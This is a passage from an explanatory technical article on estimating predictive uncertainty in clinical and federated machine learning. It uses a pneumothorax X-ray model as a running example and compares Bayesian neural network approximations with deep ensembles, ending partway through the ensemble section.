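# Uncertainty estimation with Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles in clinical decision support and federated learning

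## What does it mean for a clinical model to be uncertain?

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning concerned with how far one can trust an individual prediction. A model that reads chest X-rays may be right 90 times in 100, but a doctor can learn little from that average about a particular X-ray. Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles are two of the main methods for estimating predictive uncertainty, which is how unsure the model is about a single case, from all causes together. Both methods compare the outputs of several networks that fit the same training data about equally well. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to the early 1990s and deep ensembles to 2017.

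Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices. Its guidance on which software qualifies, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), applies the term to everything from automatic reminders to diagnostic support. Software that analyzes medical images still counts as a device. The running example here is one such device, a network that takes in a chest X-ray and returns the probability that the patient has a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse.

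### From an image to a probability

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds an offset, and applies a simple function to the result. This function is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on the training films as closely as possible.

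In the pneumothorax case the last layer produces two scores, z₁ for "pneumothorax" and z₀ for "no pneumothorax". These are not yet probabilities, since they can be negative and need not add up to one. The softmax function converts them:

p(pneumothorax) = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₀)

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. The model's confidence is the probability of the more likely answer.

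The softmax formula returns probabilities that add up to one for any input, with no option for "none of the above". Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) point out in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on medical imaging, that a high softmax score therefore does not show that the model was trained on similar cases. Even on familiar cases, the scores may not match how often the model is right, in which case the model is poorly calibrated.

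Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network can become arbitrarily confident in places where it has had no training data. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region its scores are straight-line functions of the input. If every number in a patient's data is multiplied by a growing factor, the input moves outward along a ray and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes share exactly the same rates, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit for almost any starting point, and softmax turns that gap into a probability approaching 1. Temperature scaling, a common repair that divides all the scores by a constant, only means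 that the input must move further out before the network becomes as confident.

The theorem does not apply directly to X-rays, because pixel values cannot grow without limit. It is more relevant to tables of laboratory results, where a value entered in the wrong unit can fall far outside the training range. With images, the more likely problem is overlap. A network reduces an image to a list of features before its last layer, and very different images can end up with nearly the same list. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), a study of software that picks out medical terms in clinical text, cites earlier work by Pearce and colleagues in which this overlap mattered more than extrapolation far from the training data.

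The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which developers gave a synthetic X-ray containing an apple to a model that drafts radiology reports. The model reported a left breast prosthesis, and its confidence stayed high even when they challenged the reading directly. The apple is an out-of-distribution case, an input unlike anything in the training data. The developers' system tries to screen out such inputs beforehand, but they concede that no confidence signal can fully remove the problem when a strange object resembles a familiar one.

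### The next hospital

Clinical models commonly receive unfamiliar inputs because of distribution shift, a difference between the patients or equipment they were trained on and the ones they are used on. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) lists scanner specifications, local protocols, patient demographics and clinical workflow among the factors that vary between sites.

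Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, measured how such a shift affects pneumothorax detection. They trained two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on about 191,000 films from Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested them on 1,816 films from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital's collection. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. It fell from 0.914 to 0.836 for the ResNet and from 0.935 to 0.810 for the DenseNet. The higher figures come from only 202 Stanford films, which the team had also used to pick the best version of each network, so the true drop may be somewhat smaller.

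On the Boston films they misclassified, the ResNet's average confidence was 0.83 and the DenseNet's was 0.79. Some confident errors are unavoidable because pneumothorax is rare. If a model correctly gives a large group of patients a 5% risk, about one in twenty of them will have a pneumothorax even though the model was 95% confident that they didn't.

The heat maps are harder to dismiss. The team used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, on films where the DenseNet put the probability of pneumothorax at 0.9 or more. It highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 films that showed a pneumothorax and in all eight that did not. The team's explanation is that CheXpert has an excess of cases caused by medical procedures, such as placing a catheter on the right side, so the network had learned a location as a stand-in for the disease. Eight films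 are very few, and the team calls the evidence suggestive, but a shortcut like this would produce confident errors that a softmax score cannot flag.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

More films from Boston would probably have corrected much of that error, but some uncertainty remains no matter how many films anyone collects. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a standard introduction, explains the field's terms for these two kinds of uncertainty.

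Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the model has seen, because the recorded features do not fully determine the outcome. For example, *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data*, a study of allergy risk in US survey data, estimated a 0.443 probability of sensitization for people in the middle third for IgE (an antibody involved in allergy) with a normal count of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell). The study's model, a Bayesian network, is a set of linked probability tables, not a neural network. Because the group contains both sensitized and unsensitized people, adding participants would make the estimate more precise but would not make it easier to tell whether the next patient is sensitized. Faulty recordings have the same effect. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review,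 gives disconnected leads as an example and notes that a human reader could do no better from the same data.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more relevant training data would reduce it. In the same allergy study, the estimate for people with low IgE but markedly raised eosinophils was based on 36 participants, so its interval was wide. Recruiting more such people would narrow it.

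*Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025), a study on predicting death from prostate cancer, separates two sources of epistemic uncertainty. First, the chosen family of models may be unable to express the true relation between features and outcome, as when a straight line has to fit a curve. Second, the family may contain many functions that fit the finite data, with no way of telling which is right. Large neural networks can approximate almost any function, so researchers usually ignore the first source and use "epistemic" for the second.

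Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the hospital records. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modeling convention, since the same variability can change its label when the features or the model change. In the running case, a small pneumothorax may leave no visible trace on a film taken with the patient lying down. For a model that receives only that film, the uncertainty is aleatoric, even though a CT scan would resolve it. Clinicians tend to call this kind of uncertainty epistemic. *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) uses "epistemic" for uncertainty that a further test could resolve, and contrasts it with biological variability, which no test removes. An engineer and a radiologist discussing the same patient can therefore mean different things by the same word. The formulas below follow the engineer's usage, in which the features are fixed.

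According to Hekler and Buettner, most clinical AI systems combine both kinds of uncertainty into a single confidence score, although the two call for different responses from the clinician.

### Averaging over plausible networks

Separating the two takes more than one network. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights, though many other settings would have fitted the training films about as well. These alternatives give nearly the same answers on familiar films but can differ widely on unfamiliar ones, and a single network's output doesn't show that disagreement. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the far-from-data overconfidence described above mainly to ignoring these alternatives.

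The Bayesian answer is to keep all the alternatives and weight each by how plausible the data make it. Write D for the training data, x for the new patient's film, y for the outcome and w for a complete setting of the weights. The posterior, p(w | D), is the probability distribution over the weights once the training data have been taken into account. The prediction is then

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

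The integral averages the outputs of every possible network for the film, weighting each network by its posterior probability. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice one obtains M plausible networks and takes the unweighted average of their outputs. As the training data grow without limit, the posterior converges on one answer and, Gillis and Trappenberg note, epistemic uncertainty vanishes.

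Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles are two ways to get several networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, so we can sample as many networks from it as we need. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained separately from different random starting weights. The arithmetic that follows is the same for both.

That arithmetic uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability is spread over the possible outcomes:

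H = −Σ p ln p

With two outcomes it runs from 0, when one of them is certain, to ln 2 = 0.693 at even odds. The unit is the nat. The entropy of the averaged prediction measures total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two parts:

H[p(y | x, D)] = E_w( H[p(y | x, w)] ) + I(y; w | x, D)

The first part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that this is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if one knew which network was right, so it represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second part, which represents epistemic uncertainty, is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. It measures how much, on average, learning which network was right would reveal about the patient's outcome. In practice, one computes the total and subtracts the first part to get the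 second.

Suppose five networks read the films of two patients.

| | Five estimates of the probability of pneumothorax | Mean | Total entropy (nats) | Average entropy of the single networks | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Patient B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.297 | 0.396 |

For patient A, each network's entropy is 0.693, so the average is also 0.693, and subtracting it from the averaged prediction's entropy of 0.693 leaves zero. For patient B, an estimate of 0.05 or 0.95 has an entropy of only 0.1985, so the average is (4 × 0.1985 + 0.693) / 5 = 0.297. Subtracting that from 0.693 leaves about 0.40 nats.

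A clinician who receives only the averaged probability sees 50% for both patients, and the total entropy is also the same for both. For A, all five networks give a probability of about 50%, which suggests that about half of films like this one show a pneumothorax. For B, two networks nearly rule out a pneumothorax and two are almost certain of one, and the training data are not enough to determine which pair is right. More training films like B's might resolve that disagreement, but more data would not reduce the uncertainty about A.

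Gillis and Trappenberg describe one known weakness of this split. When every network's own prediction is uncertain, mutual information stays low even if the predictions plainly differ. If the five estimates had been 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the mean would again be 0.5 and the networks would differ by as much as 40 percentage points, but the mutual information would be only 0.04 nats, a tenth of patient B's.

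A more awkward difficulty is that the sum balances even when the M networks are a poor sample of the plausible ones, and the second term can then track something other than ignorance. Blattmann and colleagues found a case of this on an artificial problem they had built to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the networks' raw scores, which is related to mutual information. For both Bayesian neural networks and ensembles, that spread followed noise in the outcomes much more closely than it followed scarcity of data.

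### Training across hospitals

The films that would settle patient B's case may well exist in another hospital that cannot hand them over. Federated learning is a way around this: several sites train a shared model by exchanging model parameters, and keep their patient records at home. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google with mobile phones in mind, along with an algorithm called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. A central server sends the current weights to the participants, called clients, or to a random selection of them. Here a client is usually a hospital. Each client trains the network for a few passes over its own records and sends the changed weights back. The server then averages what it has received, number by number, in proportion to how many examples each client holds:

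w_new = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here client k has n_k of the n examples and returns the weights w_k, so a hospital with 30,000 films counts three times as much as one with 10,000. The server sends out the average to begin the next round.

McMahan and colleagues tested weight averaging on two networks for recognizing handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this by starting all the clients from a common model in every round. Exchanging model updates does not guarantee privacy. McMahan and colleagues warn that for some simple text models, the update a phone sends back would reveal exactly which words its owner had typed.

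Clients also differ in their patients, equipment, disease frequency or amount of data, which is called heterogeneity. It amounts to distribution shift within the training process. A trauma center might have a pneumothorax on one film in ten and an outpatient clinic on almost none, and the weighted average gives more weight to whichever has more films. One response is personalization, which adapts the jointly trained model to each client, for instance by continuing to train some of its layers on that client's records alone.

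## How does a Bayesian neural network estimate uncertainty?

Building a Bayesian neural network (BNN) starts with a prior, p(w), a distribution over the weights that the developer chooses before looking at any training film. The usual choice gives every weight a Gaussian (a bell curve) centered on zero with the same standard deviation α. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training data. One gets it by multiplying the network's probabilities for the correct answer on every film. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

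p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

In logarithms the products become sums:

log p(w | D) = Σ log p(yₙ | xₙ, w) − Σ wᵢ² / 2α² + constant

Ordinary training maximizes the sum over films. The sum over weights is a penalty on large weights, called weight decay. Training with weight decay therefore looks for one peak of the posterior and discards the rest. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that most standard remedies for overfitting amount to choosing a prior in this way.

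Computing the numerator of Bayes' rule for one setting of the weights takes a single pass through the training images. The denominator, p(D), averages the likelihood over every possible setting, ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw. This integral has no exact formula because the network's layers are nonlinear. Trying only ten values per weight would take 10^1000 passes for a network with 1,000 weights, and ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, has 11.2 million. Making a prediction from the posterior also requires averaging over every possible setting of the weights.

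The posterior also has an awkward shape, with many separate peaks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 orderings, so each peak has at least that many copies. These copies are harmless because they make the same predictions. But a BNN has to cover the peaks that fit the training films equally well and make different predictions for new ones.

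### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(w), and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. In the mean-field version, q gives each weight its own Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and treats all the weights as independent. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) )

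KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log q − log p over draws from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The bound works because log p(D) equals the ELBO plus the divergence from q to the true posterior. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO shrinks that divergence without computing p(D).

The expectation in the ELBO measures fit: how well networks drawn from q predict the training labels, on average. It favors small values of σ, because random variation in the weights usually hurts the predictions. The KL term is the price of moving away from the prior. For one weight it equals

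ln(α/σ) + (σ² + μ²) / 2α² − ½

With α = 1, a weight with μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1 adds 1.85 nats to the KL term. A weight that the films do not constrain can stay at μ = 0 and σ = 1, which adds nothing. The fit term grows with the number of films but the KL term does not, so more data justifies narrower distributions.

To train by gradient descent, one needs to know how a small change in μ or σ would alter the fit, and a random draw has no such slope. The remedy is to draw the randomness separately:

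w = μ + σ × ε

Here ε is a draw from a standard Gaussian. If μ = 0.3, σ = 0.1 and ε = −1.2, the weight for this step is 0.18. With ε held fixed, the slope with respect to μ equals the slope with respect to w, and the slope with respect to σ is that slope times ε. Each training step draws one ε per weight, runs a small batch of films through the resulting network, and updates every μ and σ.

The method stores two numbers per weight, so a ResNet-18 needs 22.4 million numbers. Each prediction takes one pass per sampled network, often a few dozen in total. The method leaves out all correlation between weights and usually all but one of the posterior's peaks. In *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Kim (2026) attributes the missing peaks to the direction of the divergence. The divergence is an average over draws from q, so it is large when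 q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but a distant peak that q never visits barely affects it.

### Dropout, Laplace and SWAG

Variational inference changes how a network trains. Three cheaper methods start from ordinary training.

Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and averages many passes, each with different units off. It stores one ordinary set of weights and needs one pass per random pattern. For a given input, the spread across passes depends on the fitted weights and the dropout rate, so more training data changes the spread only by changing those. For example, if dropout removes a connection with weight w one time in ten, the connection contributes w nine times out of ten and zero otherwise, a standard deviation of 0.3w. If w and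 the dropout rate stay the same, this figure is the same whether the hospital trained on 1,000 films or a million. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) warns that the approximation can be overconfident and that dropout changes the model whose posterior is being estimated. It also cites a proof that the predictions dropout produces give zero probability to the true posterior's predictions.

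The Laplace approximation measures how sharply the posterior falls away from the peak that ordinary training found. If w* is the peak and H is the matrix of curvatures there, then

log p(w | D) ≈ log p(w* | D) − ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The Laplace approximation treats the posterior over the network's weights as a Gaussian centered on its peak, w*, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives (the curvature) of the negative log posterior at w*. In one dimension, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1. H has one entry for every pair of weights, about 1.25 × 10^14 for ResNet-18, so in practice people keep only its diagonal or blocks of it. Each prediction takes one forward pass per sampled network. The approximation covers only one peak and assumes that it is symmetrical. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) reports that the standard version works poorly in deep networks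 because the real posterior may be quite different from a Gaussian.

The last-layer version applies Laplace only to the final layer and keeps the other weights fixed. In a ResNet-18 with two outputs, that layer has 1,026 weights, so the full matrix has about a million entries and fits easily in memory. A prediction takes one pass through the network plus a small amount of sampling at the last layer. This is enough to prevent ReLU networks from approaching 100% confidence far from the data. Along a ray away from the data, the gap between the two scores and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance. If the gap is always twice its standard deviation, the probability levels off at 97.7%. However, the method can't distinguish inputs that the network maps to the same features. If an X-ray of an apple produces the same features as a breast prosthesis, both get the same uncertainty,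 because every sampled last layer receives identical input.

Making only some of a network's weights random seems to do little harm. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, 2022) compared partly and fully random networks across four approximation methods and eight datasets and found no systematic benefit from making every weight random.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during training. After the network has been trained, training continues with a fairly large, constant step size, so the weights wander around the solution. Recording them at intervals gives a mean and a variance for each weight, and keeping the last 20 or so deviations from the mean preserves some of the correlations between weights. This requires storing roughly 22 copies of the weights, and each sampled network needs one forward pass at prediction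 time. SWAG describes only the region around a single solution, and the width of that region depends partly on the step size, which is unrelated to how much information the training data contain.

### Gaps between clusters of data

The loss of correlations does most damage where patients are missing between two well-studied groups. Consider a network that predicts a measurement from one scaled laboratory value, x. Many training patients have x = 0 or x = 2, and none are near 1. The network is

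f(x) = a·ReLU(x) + c·ReLU(x − 1)

At x = 2 the output is 2a + c, which the patients there fix to within a standard deviation of 0.1. At x = 1 the output is a alone, and no patient constrains it directly. With a prior standard deviation of 1 on both weights, Bayes' rule has an exact solution here:

| | Standard deviation of the output at x = 1 (no patients) | At x = 2 (many patients) |
|---|---|---|
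| Exact posterior | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Best mean-field approximation | 0.05 | 0.14 |

In the exact posterior, a can vary widely because c falls by about 2 whenever a rises by 1, which leaves the output at x = 2 almost unchanged. The approximation treats the weights as independent, so they cannot compensate for each other in this way. It can keep the output steady at x = 2 only by making both distributions narrow, and the narrow distribution for a then keeps the output steady at x = 1 as well. As a result, the approximation understates the uncertainty in the gap by a factor of nine, and its uncertainty is lower there than for patients in the training data.

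*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work which found that the limitation applies to shallow mean-field networks and that deep ones can represent the missing patterns. This does not guarantee that training will find those patterns.

### Priors over predictions

Rudner and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing the prior. A radiologist cannot interpret a Gaussian on each weight, and would rather specify that the network should be unsure about anything unlike a chest X-ray. The researchers' objective keeps the fit term of the ELBO but measures the KL divergence between distributions over the network's outputs instead of its weights. This divergence is never larger than the one between weight distributions, because it ignores weight differences that do not affect the outputs.

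Comparing outputs on every possible input is impossible, so at each training step the method draws a few sets of "context" inputs, on which the prior is very uncertain. It approximates the network as a linear function of its weights, which makes the outputs Gaussian, so the divergence can be calculated with a formula. It uses the largest divergence among the sets as the penalty. The method makes predictions with the original network, without this approximation.

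They tested every method described so far. They trained small image networks on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and checked whether each method was less confident about handwritten digits than about clothes. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Digit detection is the chance, in percent, that a method is more uncertain about a randomly chosen digit than about a randomly chosen piece of clothing.

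| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Digit detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.7 | 0.037 | 87.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 91.0 | 0.038 | 93.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.6 | 0.012 | 88.5 |
| SWAG | 92.6 | 0.043 | 85.2 |
| Laplace | 92.3 | 0.012 | 95.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.5 | 0.019 | 89.2 |
| Function-space, plain one-color context images | 93.1 | 0.012 | 96.2 |
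| Function-space, Japanese characters as context | 93.5 | 0.010 | 99.8 |

The function-space method's excellent results depend on the choice of context images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the team used pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary training detected them 94.7% of the time and the function-space method with one-color context images 94.8%, so the elaborate prior barely helped. With photographs of other objects as context, the method reached 98.1%, about the same as a deep ensemble at 98.0%. A hospital would therefore have to guess in advance roughly what kind of unfamiliar images its model will receive. Mean-field inference did worse than ordinary training on this task, at 92.1%, although it had done better on the clothing images.

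### A reference posterior

Good scores on such tests do not show that a method closely approximates the true posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to measure this directly by sampling from the posterior as faithfully as they could, however much computation it took.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the posterior by treating the network's weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where more probable settings lie lower. To generate each new sample, the algorithm pushes the particle in a random direction and follows its motion in many small steps, using the slope of the log posterior as the force. The probability of the data, p(D), is unknown, but it doesn't affect this slope because it is the same for all weights. The algorithm then accepts or rejects the end point at random, with odds that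 depend on the numerical error built up along the way. The successive samples form a chain, which would visit every region in proportion to its posterior probability if it were infinitely long.

Each small step requires computing the slope over the entire training set. Drawing one sample for ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 took 70,248 steps. The team ran three chains on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, discarding the first 50 samples from each chain and keeping the next 240. This took more than 60 million passes through the training set, compared with perhaps a few hundred for ordinary training.

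They then compared methods that need less computation with the 720 sampled networks. "Agreement" is the share of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. "Distance" is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two to show how consistent the reference is. The corrupted images are the test images with 16 kinds of damage, such as noise, at several intensities.

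| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Agreement on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 | 72.0 |

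The sampled BNN was the most accurate of the methods compared on familiar images, and a BNN also did best at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Deep ensembles, which many researchers had regarded as a non-Bayesian alternative, came closer to the sampled posterior than variational inference did. The sampled BNN's margin over ordinary training is partly due to the lack of data augmentation, the usual practice of training on flipped and cropped copies of each image. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) reported almost 94% accuracy for the same architecture with augmentation.

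On corrupted images, the BNN did no better than one ordinary network and six points worse than the ensemble, even though people recommend BNNs for unfamiliar inputs. Members of the team offered an explanation in a follow-up paper on the dangers of Bayesian averaging under such shifts. If one corner is black on every training film, the data don't constrain the weights attached to those pixels, so the posterior leaves them as spread out as the prior did. In an ordinary network, weight decay shrinks them toward zero. When a different scanner puts noise in that corner, the sampled networks react to it at random, while the ordinary network hardly reacts.

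### Did the chains see the whole posterior?

Izmailov and colleagues checked their chains with R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within each one and is close to 1 when the chains explore the same region. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. For some individual weights it was very large, so the chains were exploring different parts of weight space even though their predictions were mostly similar. With the same total computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. The team acknowledged that no check can rule out a large region that none of the chains reached.

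Others have found more disagreement, mostly in much smaller networks. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (2020) describes 50 HMC chains that disagreed considerably on a network with 40 hidden units and 1,000 images of digits. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) sampled small networks on tables of numerical data with up to 12 chains. Adding chains kept improving the predictions, and the intervals went from being overconfident to having nearly correct coverage. They also argue that R-hat is the wrong diagnostic for BNNs, because chains on different peaks of the posterior should disagree.

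Three chains are not many by this standard. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) takes the view, which seems sensible, that HMC samples are the best available means of inspecting the true posterior, though they are not the posterior itself. In the comparison above, the ensemble's lead over variational inference is many times the variation between repeated runs, so the order of the two would probably stay the same with a better reference, though the exact distances might change.

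### Cold posteriors

A more basic objection is that an accurate posterior may not be worth having. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Florian Wenzel and colleagues sampled the posterior of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a cheaper relative of HMC and got worse predictions than from a single ordinary network. The predictions improved markedly when they sampled from a sharpened version:

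p(w | D)^(1/T), with T below 1

Wenzel's team called this a cold posterior, with temperature T. At T = 0.1, each film counts as if the hospital had collected it ten times. Bayes' rule does not justify this, and the team questioned the value of better approximations if the true posterior predicted badly.

Izmailov and colleagues replied that most of the effect came from data augmentation. When they switched it off in Wenzel's own code, the effect disappeared. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy than any other temperature they tried. Kapoor and colleagues, as summarized by Marek and colleagues, later explained how augmentation causes the effect. The usual way of adding augmentation to a BNN gives the training images too little weight in the likelihood, which makes the posterior too wide. Lowering the temperature restores the missing weight.

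Augmentation is probably not the only cause. Lorenzo Noci and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), reproduced the cold posterior effect with just one of augmentation, a poor prior, or curation. Curation matters because benchmark datasets keep only images whose labels people agree on, so the labels are cleaner than the likelihood assumes. Marek and colleagues think the common problem is that the BNN overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underfits. Instead of cooling the posterior, they used a prior that favors confident predictions. At T = 1, this prior nearly matched the accuracy of a cold posterior, but it needed about 200 sampled networks to produce probabilities as good as a cold posterior's with 20.

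Medical labels are often noisier than benchmark labels because radiologists disagree and many datasets use software to extract labels from written reports. A temperature T tuned on curated photographs could therefore make a clinical model overconfident, so it is safer to check T on local data. However, Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling made their BNN more robust to corrupted images.

### Sampling at a practical cost

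HMC at 60 million passes is practical only for research. Most recent work uses stochastic-gradient sampling, which estimates the slope from a small batch of data, adds controlled noise and skips the accept-or-reject step. The samples are slightly biased but take far less computation. In Izmailov's comparison, the best version's predictions matched HMC's on 92.7% of the familiar images, slightly more than the deep ensemble's did.

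Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for sampling over other approximations, report that drawing the samples now takes about as long as ordinary training, where it used to take 10 or 100 times longer. Most of the gain comes from starting each chain at an already trained network. They collect results from several groups:

| Network | Weights sampled | Comparison | Result with sampling |
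|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble: accuracy 0.90, log predictive density −0.30 | 0.91 and −0.26 |
| Vision Transformer, Imagenette photographs | 22 million | Deep ensemble: accuracy 0.77, log predictive density −0.99 | 0.77 and −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Averaged weights from one training run: calibration error 0.014 | 0.005 |
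| Llama 3 language model, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | Ordinary fine-tuning: out-of-distribution detection 0.80, loss on English text 4.20 | 0.95 and 4.40 |

Log predictive density is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so higher is better. The gains are mostly in the quality of the probabilities. Accuracy barely changed, and the language model got slightly worse at English. Sommer and Rügamer chose these results to support a position, and they accept that nobody can guarantee the chains converge in networks of this size.

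A newer variational method, from Kim, replaces the KL divergence by matching the gradient of log q to the gradient of the log posterior. This also avoids computing p(D) and is less prone to missing peaks in the posterior. The method runs on ResNets and Vision Transformers, but Kim scores these large networks by the ELBO, which can be high even when q has missed most of the peaks. The evidence that the method finds more peaks therefore comes mainly from small artificial problems. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) studies a different approach, which moves a population of networks toward the posterior using one batch of data at a time. Versions that use all the data at once still need too much computation for large networks.

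The remaining computational burden is at prediction time. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a modern sampled BNN can take up to 1,000 times as long per prediction as a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work, because the network must run on each film once for every stored sample. They want research to focus on compressing hundreds of samples into a few well-chosen ones.

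## How does a deep ensemble estimate uncertainty, and does making its members Bayesian help?

A deep ensemble needs only ordinary training, repeated several times, and no approximation to the posterior. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as an alternative to BNNs, which usually take longer to train and need larger changes to the training code.

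### The recipe

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss.
2. Give each of M networks its own random starting weights. The suggested default is M = 5.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffling the films differently each time.
4. For a new patient, run all M networks and average their predicted probabilities.

The original recipe also included optional training on extra copies of the inputs, altered slightly in the direction that raised the loss most.

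A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probability gets the best score on average. Suppose 20% of films of a certain kind show a pneumothorax. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. On these films the loss averages 0.50 for a network that predicts 20%, 0.64 for one that predicts 5%, and 0.69 for one that predicts 50%. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because a network that predicts 5% and one that predicts 40% get the same accuracy here. Most classifiers already train on a strictly proper rule, so the first step usually changes nothing.

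Numerical outcomes need more work, because a network trained to predict a number normally gives no indication of how far off it might be. Suppose the task is to predict how many days a patient will need a chest drain. Each member then produces two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and trains on this loss:

loss = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

If the prediction misses by two days, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19, and a variance of 16 gives 1.51. The loss is lowest when the variance matches the typical squared error, so the network learns larger variances for patients who are harder to predict. The ensemble then combines its members' outputs:

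μ* = (1/M) Σ μ_m

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ*)²

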